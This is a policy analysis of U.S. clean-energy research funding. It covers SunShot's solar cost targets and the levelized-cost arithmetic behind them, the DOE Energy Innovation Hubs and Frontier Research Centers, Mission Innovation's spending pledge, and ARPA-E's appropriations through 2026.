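### From dollars per watt to cents per kilowatt-hour

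A solar plant has no fuel bill, so most of the cost of its electricity comes from paying back the money that built it. If investors want a return of r a year and the plant lasts n years, the yearly payment on each dollar is

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At a 7 percent cost of capital over 30 years, a plant has to earn about 8.06 cents a year for each dollar it cost to build. A plant that costs $4 per watt, or $4,000 per kilowatt, therefore has to earn about $322 a year for each kilowatt of capacity.

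The plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all the time. At 25 percent, one kilowatt of capacity produces 0.25 × 8,760 hours = 2,190 kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing $322 by 2,190 gives a capital cost of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $1 per watt, the same calculation gives about 4 cents.

Maintenance, taxes and the slow decline in the panels' output add to this. The levelized cost of electricity is everything a plant costs over its life divided by all the electricity it produces. It is quite sensitive to assumptions. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2010 paper equates $1 per watt with 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in its introduction and with 3.8 cents in a table on the next page.

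The cost of solar power depends heavily on sunshine and interest rates. Average capacity factors in the United States range from 17 percent in the least sunny regions to 31 percent in the sunniest, according to *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar*, an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Seel, Kemp and colleagues, 2025). Over that range, the capital cost of a $1-per-watt plant falls from 5.4 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a capacity factor of 25 percent, it is 2.6 cents with a 4 percent cost of capital and 4.8 cents with a 10 percent cost of capital, so higher interest rates can cancel years of engineering progress.

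### Which targets the industry met

In September 2017 the U.S. Department of Energy announced that utility-scale solar had reached its 2020 goal of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That figure excluded subsidies and assumed the climate of Kansas City, according to Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot's $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar*. The department's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) put commercial systems at 11 cents, against a target of 8, and home systems at 16, against a target of 10.

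Later accounts disagree about when solar systems met the SunShot targets. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* (2021) reported that commercial systems had come 97 percent of the way to their 2020 target and home systems 93 percent. *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* (Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, reported that both had met their targets by 2020, and that utility-scale solar had met its own in 2019, not 2017.

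Their own data fit the earlier accounts better. US consumer prices rose about 44 percent between 2010 and 2024, so 6 cents in 2010 is about 8.6 cents in 2024 dollars. In 2024 dollars, utility-scale solar cost 9.3 cents in 2016 and 7.1 cents in 2017, which supports the original announcement. Home systems still cost 15.5 cents in 2020, slightly above a 10-cent target, which would be at most 14.4 cents after adjusting for inflation.

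Home systems look worse on price per watt. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* gives a market price of $2.95 in early 2025, compared with a target of $1.50, or about $2.16 after adjusting for inflation.

In November 2016, before it had met its old targets, the department set new ones that would halve costs again by 2030, to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for utilities, 4 cents for commercial systems and 5 cents for homes (U.S. Department of Energy, *SunShot Initiative Goals*). When it announced its 2017 success, it kept these goals but moved new funding toward grid reliability and energy storage. It offered up to $62 million for solar plants that store heat and up to $20 million for power electronics (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal*, 2017).

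Progress toward 3 cents has since stalled. Seel and colleagues found that plants completed in 2024 produced electricity for an average of 6 cents without tax credits, up 25 percent since 2022, mainly because of higher financing and construction costs. Adjusted for inflation, 6 cents is still below the 2020 target. *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that costs have crept up further, partly because of tariffs.

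Meeting a target can also give a government a reason to stop funding research. The department's fiscal 2026 budget request included no money for solar research, arguing that the technology was mature enough for private capital, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept. of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* shows that Congress funded it anyway.

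### Why solar got cheaper

The cost of each part of a system gives some idea of who deserves the credit. The table shows these costs in 2024 dollars per watt for large plants whose panels follow the sun, using figures from Ramasamy and colleagues.

| Part | Late 2010 | Late 2012 | Early 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | $2.75 | $0.86 | $0.45 |
| Inverters (power electronics) | $0.41 | $0.24 | $0.08 |
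| Other equipment | $0.84 | $0.63 | $0.32 |
| Labor | $0.70 | $0.64 | $0.18 |
| Other soft costs | $1.18 | $0.70 | $0.40 |
| Total | $5.88 | $3.07 | $1.43 |

Modules account for just over half of the fall. More than four fifths of the drop in module prices had happened by late 2012, less than two years after SunShot began. Its research projects could hardly have reached mass production by then.

Solar panel factories had been expanding for years. Between 2005 and 2008 the industry was short of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, and spot prices passed $500 a kilogram. Producers responded by building more capacity. The U.S. Department of Energy's vision study reports that the world's capacity to make panels grew from 1.4 gigawatts a year in 2004 to 22.5 gigawatts a year by the end of 2010. The end of the shortage had brought panel prices back to their long-term trend by 2010,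 and they kept falling after that.

Much of the later fall in module prices came from China. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) estimates that Chinese modules are about six times cheaper than modules in protected markets such as Japan, and attributes about half of a recent tenfold fall in world prices to China. The true share may be higher, because if Chinese manufacturing made modules six times cheaper, other causes need to explain only a further fall of about 1.7 times. But modules in protected markets may also be expensive for other reasons, so the comparison is crude.

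The same paper calculates that China accounts for only 0.05 percent of the historical price decline. It gets this figure by dividing China's fivefold reduction by the total 10,000-fold reduction, a method that makes any recent improvement look tiny. Measured by the number of times the price halved, China's share is about a sixth.

Demand and manufacturing are hard to separate, because companies build bigger factories when they expect more customers. From 1976 to 2010, module prices fell by about 20 percent each time the world's cumulative production doubled. Other changes during that period caused some of the decline. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cites an analysis by Louwen and van Sark in which the price decline attributed to production fell from 21 to 15.6 percent per doubling after they accounted for other factors.

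Better technology also lowered costs. *Revisiting Thin Silicon for Photovoltaics* (2019) credits the fall in module costs between 2010 and 2018 to higher efficiency, faster production, savings on materials and economies of scale. Typical efficiency rose from 14 to 19 percent. At a constant cost per square meter, this alone would have cut the cost per watt by about 26 percent, far less than the actual fall.

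The department's 2010 forecast is weak evidence that SunShot lowered solar prices. Its staff expected $2.20 per watt by 2016 without a new program, and the actual price was well below that, but the gap mostly shows that the forecast was too pessimistic. The staff thought silicon modules might bottom out at around 73 cents per watt, and that reaching 50 cents would almost certainly mean giving up thick glass and large amounts of purified silicon. Instead, silicon panels reached 50 cents through incremental improvements and enormous factories. By late 2024 the average factory price of a module was 10 cents per watt, according to NREL.

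SunShot had a better chance of affecting American soft costs, which Chinese factories could not reduce. Between late 2010 and early 2020, soft costs other than labor for home systems fell from $2.93 to $1.83 per watt in 2024 dollars, a drop of 38 percent, while module prices fell by 82 percent. Some of the 38 percent may be SunShot's doing, though installers would have become more efficient with practice anyway. (The laboratory also began counting more kinds of soft cost in 2017, which hides some of the progress.)

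None of these studies isolates SunShot's effect. American research may also have helped foreign manufacturers, since *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* finds that learning in one country spreads to others within a few years. Still, the timing and the choice of technology suggest that utility-scale solar would have reached 6 cents at about the same time without SunShot. The program's record on soft costs is harder to judge.

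### ARPA-E's program metrics

ARPA-E sets numerical targets for individual programs. Its MOSAIC program capped the cost of solar panels at $125 per square meter, which shows how a funder can turn a price into a specification. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, so a square meter of panel with 25 percent efficiency produces about 250 watts. At SunShot's module target of 50 cents per watt, that square meter can cost $125, a figure that also appears in the 2010 paper. MOSAIC kept the same ceiling but required more than 30 percent efficiency in very sunny regions, which works out to about 42 cents per watt.

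Nobody could hold a single SunShot team responsible for the national price of solar power, so SunShot's managers also needed smaller targets. A team can measure the cost and efficiency of its own panel, and a program director can end the project if it falls behind. The Department of Energy therefore attached yes-or-no technical milestones to its awards.

A program can meet its metrics and still be too small to matter, so a funder may also want to set a minimum scale. For instance, it could require that a program have the potential to affect at least one quad of energy use a year. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 293 billion kilowatt-hours, and the United States uses a little under 100 quads a year. The rule would exclude ideas that could affect less than about 1 percent of the country's energy use, which would give ARPA-E's question "if it works, will it matter?" a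 numerical threshold. But applying the rule would require forecasting how many people will adopt a technology that does not exist yet. An enthusiastic program director could usually find a forecast that passes, so the test would work better for rejecting small ideas than for ranking large ones.

### What makes a good target

People need a consistent way to measure progress toward a target. Solar costs are easier to measure than most research outcomes (AI safety research may have nothing comparable), but even they leave room for disagreement. For the same large plants completed in 2024, Seel and colleagues report an average cost of $1.61 per watt of alternating current, or $1.22 per watt of direct current.

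Definitions also change. Until 2022 the department's standard commercial system was a 200-kilowatt rooftop installation. In 2023 it became a 3-megawatt system on the ground, in 2024 a similar one with sheep grazing around it, and in 2025 a 250-kilowatt system on a school roof. The benchmark price was $1.89 per watt in 2023, $1.55 in 2024 and $1.98 in 2025. The department disclosed the changes and had sensible reasons for them, but they make it hard to tell whether commercial solar is getting cheaper.

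A target should also be hard to game. The department pays the laboratories whose benchmarks show whether it has succeeded, and small changes in assumptions can move the result by a cent or more. Nothing suggests that anyone rigged SunShot's figures. Since 2024 three laboratories have collected data from separate groups of companies, which makes manipulation harder. Plants' power sales contracts offer another check, because a company has to sell at the price it quotes. But contract prices reflect subsidies, so they cannot replace the benchmarks.

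The target also has to measure what people want, and cost per kilowatt-hour does this better than cost per watt. Suppose that mounting panels on trackers raises the price of a plant from $1.00 to $1.10 per watt and its capacity factor from 25 to 30 percent. The capital cost of its electricity falls from 3.7 to 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a target in dollars per watt would discourage the change.

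Even cost per kilowatt-hour doesn't account for when the electricity is produced. Solar plants in the same region all produce most of their power around midday, so each new plant makes midday power less valuable. Seel and colleagues estimate that solar power was worth an average of 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on US wholesale markets in 2024, about half of what it cost to produce at plants finished that year. In California, which gets 30 percent of its electricity from solar, it was worth 1.8 cents. Cost was a good target while solar was rare and expensive, but it became a worse one as solar spread. The department's shift toward storage and the grid in 2017 was therefore reasonable, whatever its political motives.

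Finally, it helps if a funder can divide the target into parts and give each to a different team. Costs are convenient for this because they add up, so ten cents saved on wiring is worth as much as ten cents saved on panels. But the parts affect each other. A more efficient panel needs less land, framing and labor per watt, so the panel team can lower the installation team's costs.

SunShot's managers were right to keep the total cost as the main target, because the way they divided it among components turned out to be wrong. In early 2017, a large plant cost almost exactly $1 per watt in 2010 dollars. Modules cost about 31 cents of that, well below their 50-cent target, while installation and everything else cost about 63 cents, well above their 40-cent target. The industry met the overall target only because modules had become much cheaper than the department had planned.

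## Research concentrated in one institution: Energy Innovation Hubs and Energy Frontier Research Centers

The Department of Energy has also funded Energy Innovation Hubs, each a single large team given about $25 million a year to take a technology from basic science to a prototype. It opened three in 2010 and two more over the next few years. SunShot's planners considered using a Hub for solar power but decided against it. The Hubs' record is uneven. The best had a well-understood problem and customers waiting for the answer, while Congress cut the worst to a fraction of its size within its first five years.

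### Three sizes of bet

The department also funds Energy Frontier Research Centers, which are much smaller than Hubs. Each center brings together researchers, often from several institutions, to work on one problem in basic science, such as how to make a material that captures and releases carbon dioxide. The table compares Hubs and centers with an ARPA-E program, mostly using figures from the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force Report to Support the Evaluation of New Funding Constructs* (2014).

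| | ARPA-E program | Frontier Research Center | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | about $30 million in all, for 10–15 separate projects | $2–5 million a year for one group | about $25 million a year for one large team |
| Duration | three or four years | four or five years, renewable by competition | five years, renewable once |
| Who sets the agenda | the program director | researchers, within priorities set at scientific workshops | the department picks the problem and the Hub's director plans the research |
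| How work stops | the agency ends a project that misses milestones | the department cuts funding after a review, or the center loses the next competition | the department or Congress cuts funding, or the department declines to renew |

Over five years, one Hub costs as much as four ARPA-E programs with a combined 40 to 60 projects. Its funding is also less certain, because Hubs and centers, unlike ARPA-E's projects, depend on what Congress provides each year.

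The department launched 46 Energy Frontier Research Centers in August 2009 and planned to spend $777 million on them over five years. It had held 12 workshops, with about 1,500 participants, to decide which scientific problems mattered most. After reviewing the centers' early work, it reduced funding for six and raised it for a few, according to the Basic Energy Sciences Advisory Committee's *Report of the Committee of Visitors for the Energy Frontier Research Centers* (2013). The economic stimulus had paid for over a third of the first round, so less money was available when the awards ran out in 2014. The centers had to compete for it with new applicants, and only 22 of the 46 won renewal.

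The Basic Energy Sciences Advisory Committee's *Committee of Visitors Review Report 2013-2016* (2017) records that by late 2016 the centers had produced more than 2,800 papers that they had fully funded, and over 550 patent applications. The committee admired the science but noticed that the review forms stressed merit and appropriate methods, which tends to favor conservative proposals. ARPA-E's founders saw the same weakness in ordinary peer review.

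### Chu's "Bell Lab-lets"

The Hubs were the idea of Steven Chu, who became Energy Secretary in 2009. Chu had won a Nobel Prize for research at Bell Laboratories, the AT&T research arm that invented the transistor, and he wanted to build small versions of it called "Bell Lab-lets". Bell Labs employed basic scientists and engineers in the same organization, so they could work on a discovery without waiting for another institution to notice it. MIT Technology Review's *DOE Energy Hubs on the Brink* (2009) explains that its leading researchers could also make decisions quickly.

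In its own case for the Hubs, reproduced by the American Institute of Physics, the department also cited the laboratories that built the atomic bomb and developed radar. It proposed Hubs for problems that the usual ways of organizing research had not solved.

These models differed in purpose. According to Physics Today's *Congress rejects most of Chu's energy 'Bell Lab-lets'* (2009), admirers of Bell Labs chiefly remember that it let scientists follow their curiosity for years without a product in mind. The bomb project had one goal and was under wartime pressure. A Hub, with five years to produce results, was closer to the wartime laboratories but had a much smaller budget. Most Hubs also lacked a customer for their inventions, whereas Bell Labs had AT&T and the wartime laboratories had the military.

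Chu asked for $280 million for eight Hubs in fiscal 2010, or $35 million each. Congress provided $66 million for three. House appropriators, who had at one point recommended money for only one, worried that Hubs would duplicate the Frontier Research Centers and ARPA-E. More than ten of the new centers already worked largely or entirely on batteries, so Congress rejected a battery Hub. Two years later, it funded Hubs for batteries and for critical materials, such as the rare earth metals in magnets.

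### Simulating nuclear reactors

The first Hub, the Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL), opened in July 2010 under Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Light water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, are the standard kind in the United States. CASL was created to simulate them on the Department of Energy's supercomputers accurately enough that companies could run them longer and at higher power.

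Reactors are hard to simulate because the processes inside them affect one another. Neutrons split atoms and heat the fuel, the heat changes the density of the water, and the water's density changes how many neutrons go on to split more atoms. CASL combined models of these processes in one program, VERA, and tested it on a working reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee. Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, and the utility that runs it were partners in the Hub.

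One use for VERA was to help judge whether a reactor could safely run for 80 years instead of 60. Neutrons slowly change the properties of the steel vessel around the fuel, and the vessel is too expensive to replace. Operators put metal samples inside the vessel and test them later, but the samples cover only a few places. VERA could estimate the neutron exposure everywhere else in the vessel.

In 2015, the year CASL's renewal was due, its director, Jess Gehin, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that Westinghouse had used VERA to check its own calculations for a new reactor, the AP1000 (*Department of Energy Oversight*, 2015). Gehin acknowledged that VERA had come too late to affect the AP1000's license or the license extensions then under review.

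Two members of Congress doubted that taxpayers should pay for this research. Alan Grayson estimated that the world's light water reactors would cost half a trillion dollars to replace, and asked why their owners didn't fund the research themselves. Gehin replied that companies shared the costs and supplied data, but had nothing as large as CASL. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the companies would have refused to pay more. Dana Rohrabacher compared the work to improving the steam engine and wanted the money to go to new kinds of reactor.

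Rohrabacher's complaint also suggests why CASL did well. Scientists already understood most of the physics, and the users could say what they needed. CASL planned its work in six-month blocks and took advice from a council of more than 25 companies and other industry organizations. A Hub for an untried reactor design would have had a harder time.

### Five times the energy at a fifth of the cost

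The Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR), led by Argonne National Laboratory, began in December 2012 with $120 million for five years. It promised batteries that would store five times as much energy as the lithium-ion batteries of the day, at a fifth of the cost, within five years. Meeting both targets at a steady pace would have meant raising energy density by 38 percent and cutting costs by 28 percent every year. JCESR planned two prototypes, one for cars and one for the electricity grid, and left it to others to improve lithium-ion batteries.

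Its researchers first used computer models of complete batteries to estimate how well each design could perform and what it would cost. They then worked backward to determine how good each material had to be. Other software searched thousands of possible materials for ones that might qualify, and chemists made and tested the most promising. Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer and partner, could warn them early about materials too corrosive to use in a factory.

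JCESR explored widely for about a year and a half, then settled on four designs and dropped others, including lithium-oxygen batteries. In its third year it began forming small groups that had a few months to decide whether an approach was worth continuing. The Hub's own staff were actively managing projects, much as a program director would.

JCESR missed its target. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced and Sustainable Energy* credits it with four prototypes, three startups and a threefold increase in energy density. That increase would be impressive in a commercial battery, but laboratory prototypes often have other faults, such as wearing out quickly. The cost target was also flawed because its baseline was the lithium-ion batteries of 2012. Lithium-ion batteries kept getting cheaper, so JCESR could have reached its target without producing a competitive battery.

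The department nevertheless renewed JCESR in 2018 at $24 million a year. The new plan emphasized the basic science of materials that researchers could combine into batteries for different purposes, according to the DOE Office of Science's *DOE Energy Innovation Hubs*. This was a sensible response to the results of the first five years, but it moved JCESR toward the kind of work that Frontier Research Centers already did.

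### Fuel from sunlight

The Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis (JCAP), led by the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, received $122 million for its first five years. It set out to build a device that would use sunlight to split water and make hydrogen fuel ten times more efficiently than plants make their food.

JCAP started badly. It published 14 papers in its first two years, though it was also building laboratories. Its research milestones had no dates, and its reports described experiments at length without explaining whether they had brought a working device any closer. Outside reviewers told JCAP in 2011 to make changes, but it left many of them undone. The department found JCAP's reply to the next review so inadequate that it asked for another reply.

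A new director took over in 2013. That year's project plan went to the other extreme, with 750 tasks, which made it hard to see whether the important ones were on schedule. When JCAP came up for renewal, department officials accepted that its first five years had been less productive than they wanted, but thought it had made substantial progress in the last two.

By 2015, JCAP had built devices that turned about 10 percent of the energy in sunlight into hydrogen. This met its goal of outperforming plants, most of which store less than 1 percent. But a solar panel with 20 percent efficiency, wired to ordinary water-splitting equipment with 70 percent efficiency, would turn 14 percent into hydrogen. JCAP's device would have to be cheaper or simpler to be worth using, and the goal covered neither cost nor simplicity.

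JCAP's tools may have been more useful than its devices. It learned to make and test large numbers of catalysts in weeks instead of years, and set up a laboratory that measured catalysts under standard conditions so researchers could compare results.

In 2015 the department renewed JCAP for $75 million over five years, with a new and harder goal of turning carbon dioxide into liquid fuel. It did not let anyone else apply. Officials argued that a new team would need years to build what JCAP already had. This was true, but the same argument would favor the existing team at almost any Hub. The six scientists who reviewed the plan had about two weeks between the proposal deadline and their meeting, and none specialized in carbon dioxide chemistry, which was now central to the Hub.

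### What outside reviewers concluded

The Secretary's advisory board judged in 2014 that ARPA-E and the Frontier Research Centers were generally working as planned. It was less sure about the Hubs and found that some had performed weakly. The worst, led by Pennsylvania State University, was a Hub for energy-efficient buildings. Congress stopped calling it a Hub in the 2014 budget, and the department shrank it to a $10 million consortium. Randy Weber, who chaired the 2015 hearing, blamed its cost, poor performance and lack of clear goals.

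The board traced much of the trouble to management. Universities had little experience of running projects this large, whereas national laboratories were good at project management. The board recommended that each Hub have a strong leader on site from the start and a midterm review in which closure was a real possibility. It also thought it wasteful to make a new Hub spend its full budget immediately.

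The board thought some large projects managed their science well, though. These were the three Bioenergy Research Centers, which the department had funded since 2007 at about $25 million a year each. All three began from the same published plan for making fuel from plants, but they organized themselves differently. One worked mainly in a single building, while another spread its work across many institutions. A funder with three such centers can compare them, which it can't do with a single Hub.

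The advisory reviews were not very independent. Persis Drell, who chaired the committee's 2013 review, also sat on the advisory board's task force. Ten of the 15 academics on the 2016 panel had funding from the office whose programs they were reviewing. The committee's praise for that office's management, which grew stronger with each review, is therefore weaker evidence than its account of JCAP's missed instructions.

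The Government Accountability Office's *DOE Activities and Costs to Oversee Investments* (2017) more narrowly examined how the three offices that had run Hubs choose priorities and supervise research, and what the supervision costs. None of these reviews compared a Hub with similar researchers who had received the same money in smaller pieces, so there is no equivalent of the studies of ARPA-E's startups.

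Diaz Anadon (2012), in *Missions-oriented RD&D Institutions in Energy Between 2000 and 2010*, compared the energy research institutions of the United States, Britain and China. They differed in how far governments coordinated their programs, how much say businesses had in running them, and whether each institution had one mission or several. These differences help explain the Hubs' problems. Congress worried about duplication, which was a coordination problem, because the department had created three new kinds of institution in two years. CASL and JCESR gave companies a real say in their research, but JCAP had no solar fuel industry to consult.

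### What came after the Hubs

The department planned for Hubs to last at most ten years. JCAP closed in September 2021, and the *JCAP 2021 Final Science Report* describes it as "a bold experiment in research organization". In 2020 the department had chosen two successors to share $100 million over five years, according to the Basic Energy Sciences Advisory Committee's *Committee of Visitors Review Report 2017-2020* (2020). The Liquid Sunlight Alliance (LiSA), led by Caltech, received $60 million. The other, led by the University of North Carolina, combines semiconductors that absorb light with catalysts made of individual molecules.

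The department did much the same with batteries. By late 2024 it was preparing to fund two new storage Hubs, giving priority to cheap and abundant materials. Splitting each subject between two teams spreads the risk a little, but Caltech's second win suggests that the first winner keeps a large advantage even in an open competition.

Congress wrote the Hubs into law in 2018, after funding them for eight years without specific authorization. The status of individual Hubs in 2026 is less clear. The Office of Science's website still describes JCESR as a current Hub, though its second award ran only to 2023, and the first awards to the two solar fuel Hubs were due to end in 2025. The Frontier Research Centers have been easier to renew piece by piece. The department held competitions in 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020, and used the 2020 competition to move into quantum information, microelectronics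 and plastics recycling.

### When to concentrate and when to spread

Suppose a funder has $125 million and five rival approaches to a problem, and that $25 million would give any one of them a 10 percent chance of success. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Backing a single approach is better only if five times the money would make it more than four times as likely to succeed. That seldom happens, because researchers usually run the most useful experiments first. So when nobody knows which approach will work, spreading the money is normally better.

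The answer changes if each approach needs a $50 million machine, because $25 million would then give an approach almost no chance of success. Researchers can share equipment without working under the same director, although shared equipment is the most common argument for a large institution. JCAP's testing laboratory could serve rival teams, and ARPA-E paid national laboratories to take instruments to several fusion companies.

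A better reason to concentrate research in one institution is that the parts of a technology depend on each other. Savings on different parts of a solar plant mostly add up, but the light absorber, catalyst and membrane in a solar fuel device all have to survive in the same liquid. A catalyst that works only in acid is useless with an absorber that dissolves in acid. Separate teams could each meet their own milestones and end up with parts that don't work together, so someone needs the authority to make one team change its work to suit another's. CASL's simulations also had parts that depended on each other.

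JCAP and JCESR were difficult cases because they had linked parts but no agreed approach. JCESR responded by pursuing several designs inside the Hub and narrowing them later. That is cheaper than funding several Hubs, but the people deciding which designs to drop work alongside the people whose designs they are dropping. JCESR's director, George Crabtree, told Congress that it avoided taking on researchers who duplicated someone it already had. This saves money but prevents two teams from racing to solve the same problem. *Transforming Energy Innovation*, a 2009 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that Diaz Anadon co-wrote, recommends exploring several approaches early on and having enough researchers in one place to make quick progress. Proposals for one large AI safety institute face the same difficulty, since researchers disagree about which approaches will work.

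Concentrating research in one institution also makes it harder to end the funding. More than half of the original Frontier Research Centers failed to win renewal in 2014, and the program continued. Closing a Hub means dispersing a team that took years to assemble and leaving expensive laboratories idle, so officials have good reasons to give it another chance. The advisory board suggested funding speculative ideas at a lower level first, and creating a Hub only when scientists and companies widely expect a breakthrough within five to ten years. By that standard, JCAP and JCESR should probably have started as several smaller projects, while CASL was a reasonable Hub from the beginning.

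## Keeping public research budgets: Mission Innovation and ARPA-E's appropriations

In November 2015, at the Paris climate conference, 20 governments said they would try to double their public spending on clean energy research within five years. As a group they fell well short, and none faced a penalty. The US Congress decides ARPA-E's funding each year. It has kept the agency open despite repeated attempts to close or shrink it, but cut its budget by about a quarter in fiscal 2026.

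### The promise to double

The governments called their agreement Mission Innovation. The founders included the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany and Britain, and together they accounted for most of the world's public spending on clean energy research. Four more countries and the European Commission joined later.

The pledge was voluntary, and each government chose its own baseline, the level of spending it promised to double. Some used a single year and others averaged several. Each also defined clean energy for itself, and only some included nuclear power. The US baseline was about $6.4 billion in fiscal 2016, so doubling meant reaching $12.8 billion by fiscal 2021. Britain promised to go from £200 million to £400 million.

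Whether a country kept its promise can depend on these choices. Suppose a country spent $60 million on solar and wind research in 2013, $80 million in 2014 and $130 million in 2015, when it paid for an unusually large test project. In 2020 it spends $180 million. That is double the three-year average of $90 million, but only 38 percent more than in 2015. If the country also spends a steady $70 million a year on nuclear research and counts that as clean, the increase over the three-year average is 56 percent.

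The members' baselines totaled about $15 billion a year. By Mission Innovation's own tracking, their annual spending was roughly $5 billion higher by the end of the five years, an increase of about a third, but each government had chosen its own definitions. The International Energy Agency collects research budgets under common categories, so its data are better for comparing countries, but China and India are not full members and their data are less complete.

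The United States accounted for more than two fifths of the combined baseline, so the group had little chance of doubling its spending without it. President Obama asked Congress for a large increase for fiscal 2017 and did not get it. The Trump administration then abandoned the goal and proposed deep cuts to energy research. Congress rejected most of the cuts, and US spending rose but stayed far below $12.8 billion.

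Zdenka Myslikova and Kelly Sims Gallagher reviewed the initiative in *Mission Innovation is mission critical* (2020) and urged governments to continue it. It is hard to know whether the pledge raised spending, because governments that signed were probably more inclined than others to spend on clean energy. Studies of ARPA-E's startups have the same selection problem.

A second phase began in June 2021 without a common spending target. Members' failure to double their spending in the first phase probably made a second doubling pledge unattractive, and their varied baselines had made the first one hard to check. Members instead joined "missions" with goals for the technology itself. The hydrogen mission, for example, aims to cut the full cost of clean hydrogen to $2 per kilogram by 2030. These goals are more like SunShot's price target, but no single government is responsible for meeting them.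 Most are due in 2030, so in 2026 it is too early to judge them.

### ARPA-E's budget since 2009

Obama's pledge could not bind Congress, which decides what the US government spends. Congress has also used that power to protect ARPA-E's research funding from presidents who wanted to cut it.

ARPA-E began with $415 million in 2009, nearly all of it from the economic stimulus. That money had to last, because the agency got nothing in the regular budget for fiscal 2010 and only about $180 million for 2011. Its budget then grew fairly steadily, to $306 million in 2017.

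All four budgets of the first Trump administration proposed closing ARPA-E, but Congress increased its funding each year. For fiscal 2021, House Appropriations Committee Democrats backed $435 million, and Congress appropriated $427 million.

For fiscal 2026, the second Trump administration proposed cutting ARPA-E's budget by 57 percent, from $460 million to $200 million, instead of eliminating the agency. The House bill provided $350 million and the Senate's $414 million, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Congress settled on $350 million, and the president signed the bill on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

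In April 2026 the administration again requested about $200 million, this time for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved $300 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). As with Mission Innovation, whether that is an increase or a cut depends on the baseline. It is 50 percent more than the request, but 14 percent less than the agency received in 2026 and 35 percent less than it received in 2025.

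Senate appropriators were slower, publishing their draft for the Department of Energy on November 12, six weeks into the new fiscal year (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). By then the government was running on a stopgap law. Congress had passed it unusually early, at the start of September, to keep the government open past the midterm elections (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The stopgap was due to expire on December 11, and in early December ARPA-E still had no final budget for the year.

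### Why Congress kept paying

A president's budget is only a request, and ARPA-E has had supporters in both parties. For 2027, a Republican-controlled House committee approved $100 million more for the agency than a Republican president had requested. Democrats tend to value its work on emissions, while conservatives such as C3 Solutions defend it as a way to improve energy security and stay ahead of other countries.

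ARPA-E has also funded small businesses, national laboratories and universities in nearly every state, as the Energy Sciences Coalition (2025) pointed out in a letter urging Congress to "maintain" $500 million for the agency, which had been getting $460 million. Many members of Congress therefore have a local recipient who would object to closing it. ARPA-E is also cheap to keep, since its $350 million was about 0.7 percent of the Department of Energy's budget for 2026.

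ARPA-E's survival is not strong evidence that its results persuaded Congress. The Federation of American Scientists found that Congress rejected most of the eliminations proposed for the Department of Energy in fiscal 2026, including those of programs with quite different records. Congress made its deepest cuts to solar research, at 31 percent, and wind, at 27 percent, while hydrogen lost only 6 percent. ARPA-E's 24 percent cut puts it closer to the programs the administration disliked most than to those Congress protected.

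An agency that covers every technology may also have weaker allies than one that covers a single industry. *Five Takeaways for the Energy Sector* (Lane, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the department's technology commercialization office, which has no industry like nuclear or oil to argue for it. Lane, Thompson and colleagues work for Third Way, a center-left think tank that lobbies for energy research money, so they know the process firsthand but are not neutral. ARPA-E has a similar weakness, though its recipients partly make up for it.

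### Three-year programs on one-year budgets

ARPA-E's programs last about three years, but Congress sets the agency's budget one year at a time. The agency therefore sets aside the full amount of each award at the start.

Suppose an agency starts $300 million of three-year projects every year. If it pays in equal annual installments, each year it owes $100 million to new projects and $200 million to those started in the previous two years. If Congress then cuts its budget to $200 million, the older projects take all the money and the agency can't start anything new. If it instead pays for each project in full at the start, the older ones are already funded and it can still start $200 million of new work.

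A budget cut at ARPA-E falls mainly on programs that do not exist yet. The administration's 2027 request would keep spending on staff and overhead at $40 million but cut project money by 48 percent, from $310 million to $160 million. Staff and overhead would then take up a fifth of the agency's budget, compared with less than a tenth in 2025. Some of that is reasonable, because staff have to supervise projects from earlier years, but the agency would be paying for nearly the same organization to start about half as much research. The Department of Energy planned up to two new focused programs for 2027, along with an open call and more SCALEUP awards. For 2026 it had planned up to four new focused programs, even at the lower budget it was then requesting.

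This makes the program director's job less attractive. Someone who joined in early 2025 might have expected to compete with colleagues for $420 million a year in project money. After 18 months of preparation, they would be ready to launch a program in mid-2026, when the agency had $310 million for projects and the president was asking for $160 million. Directors serve only three years, so they can't wait for a better budget.

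ARPA-E's staff shrank from the equivalent of 71 full-time posts in fiscal 2024 to 67 in 2025 and 63 in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's budget documents. Some program directors are on loan from other employers, such as universities, and the number of posts filled this way fell from 13 to 9 between 2025 and 2026. The department's reorganization accounts for some of the planned reductions, and nobody has measured how many candidates turned down a job because of the budget. But even a modest effect on recruiting could do lasting damage, because the agency relies heavily on its program directors.

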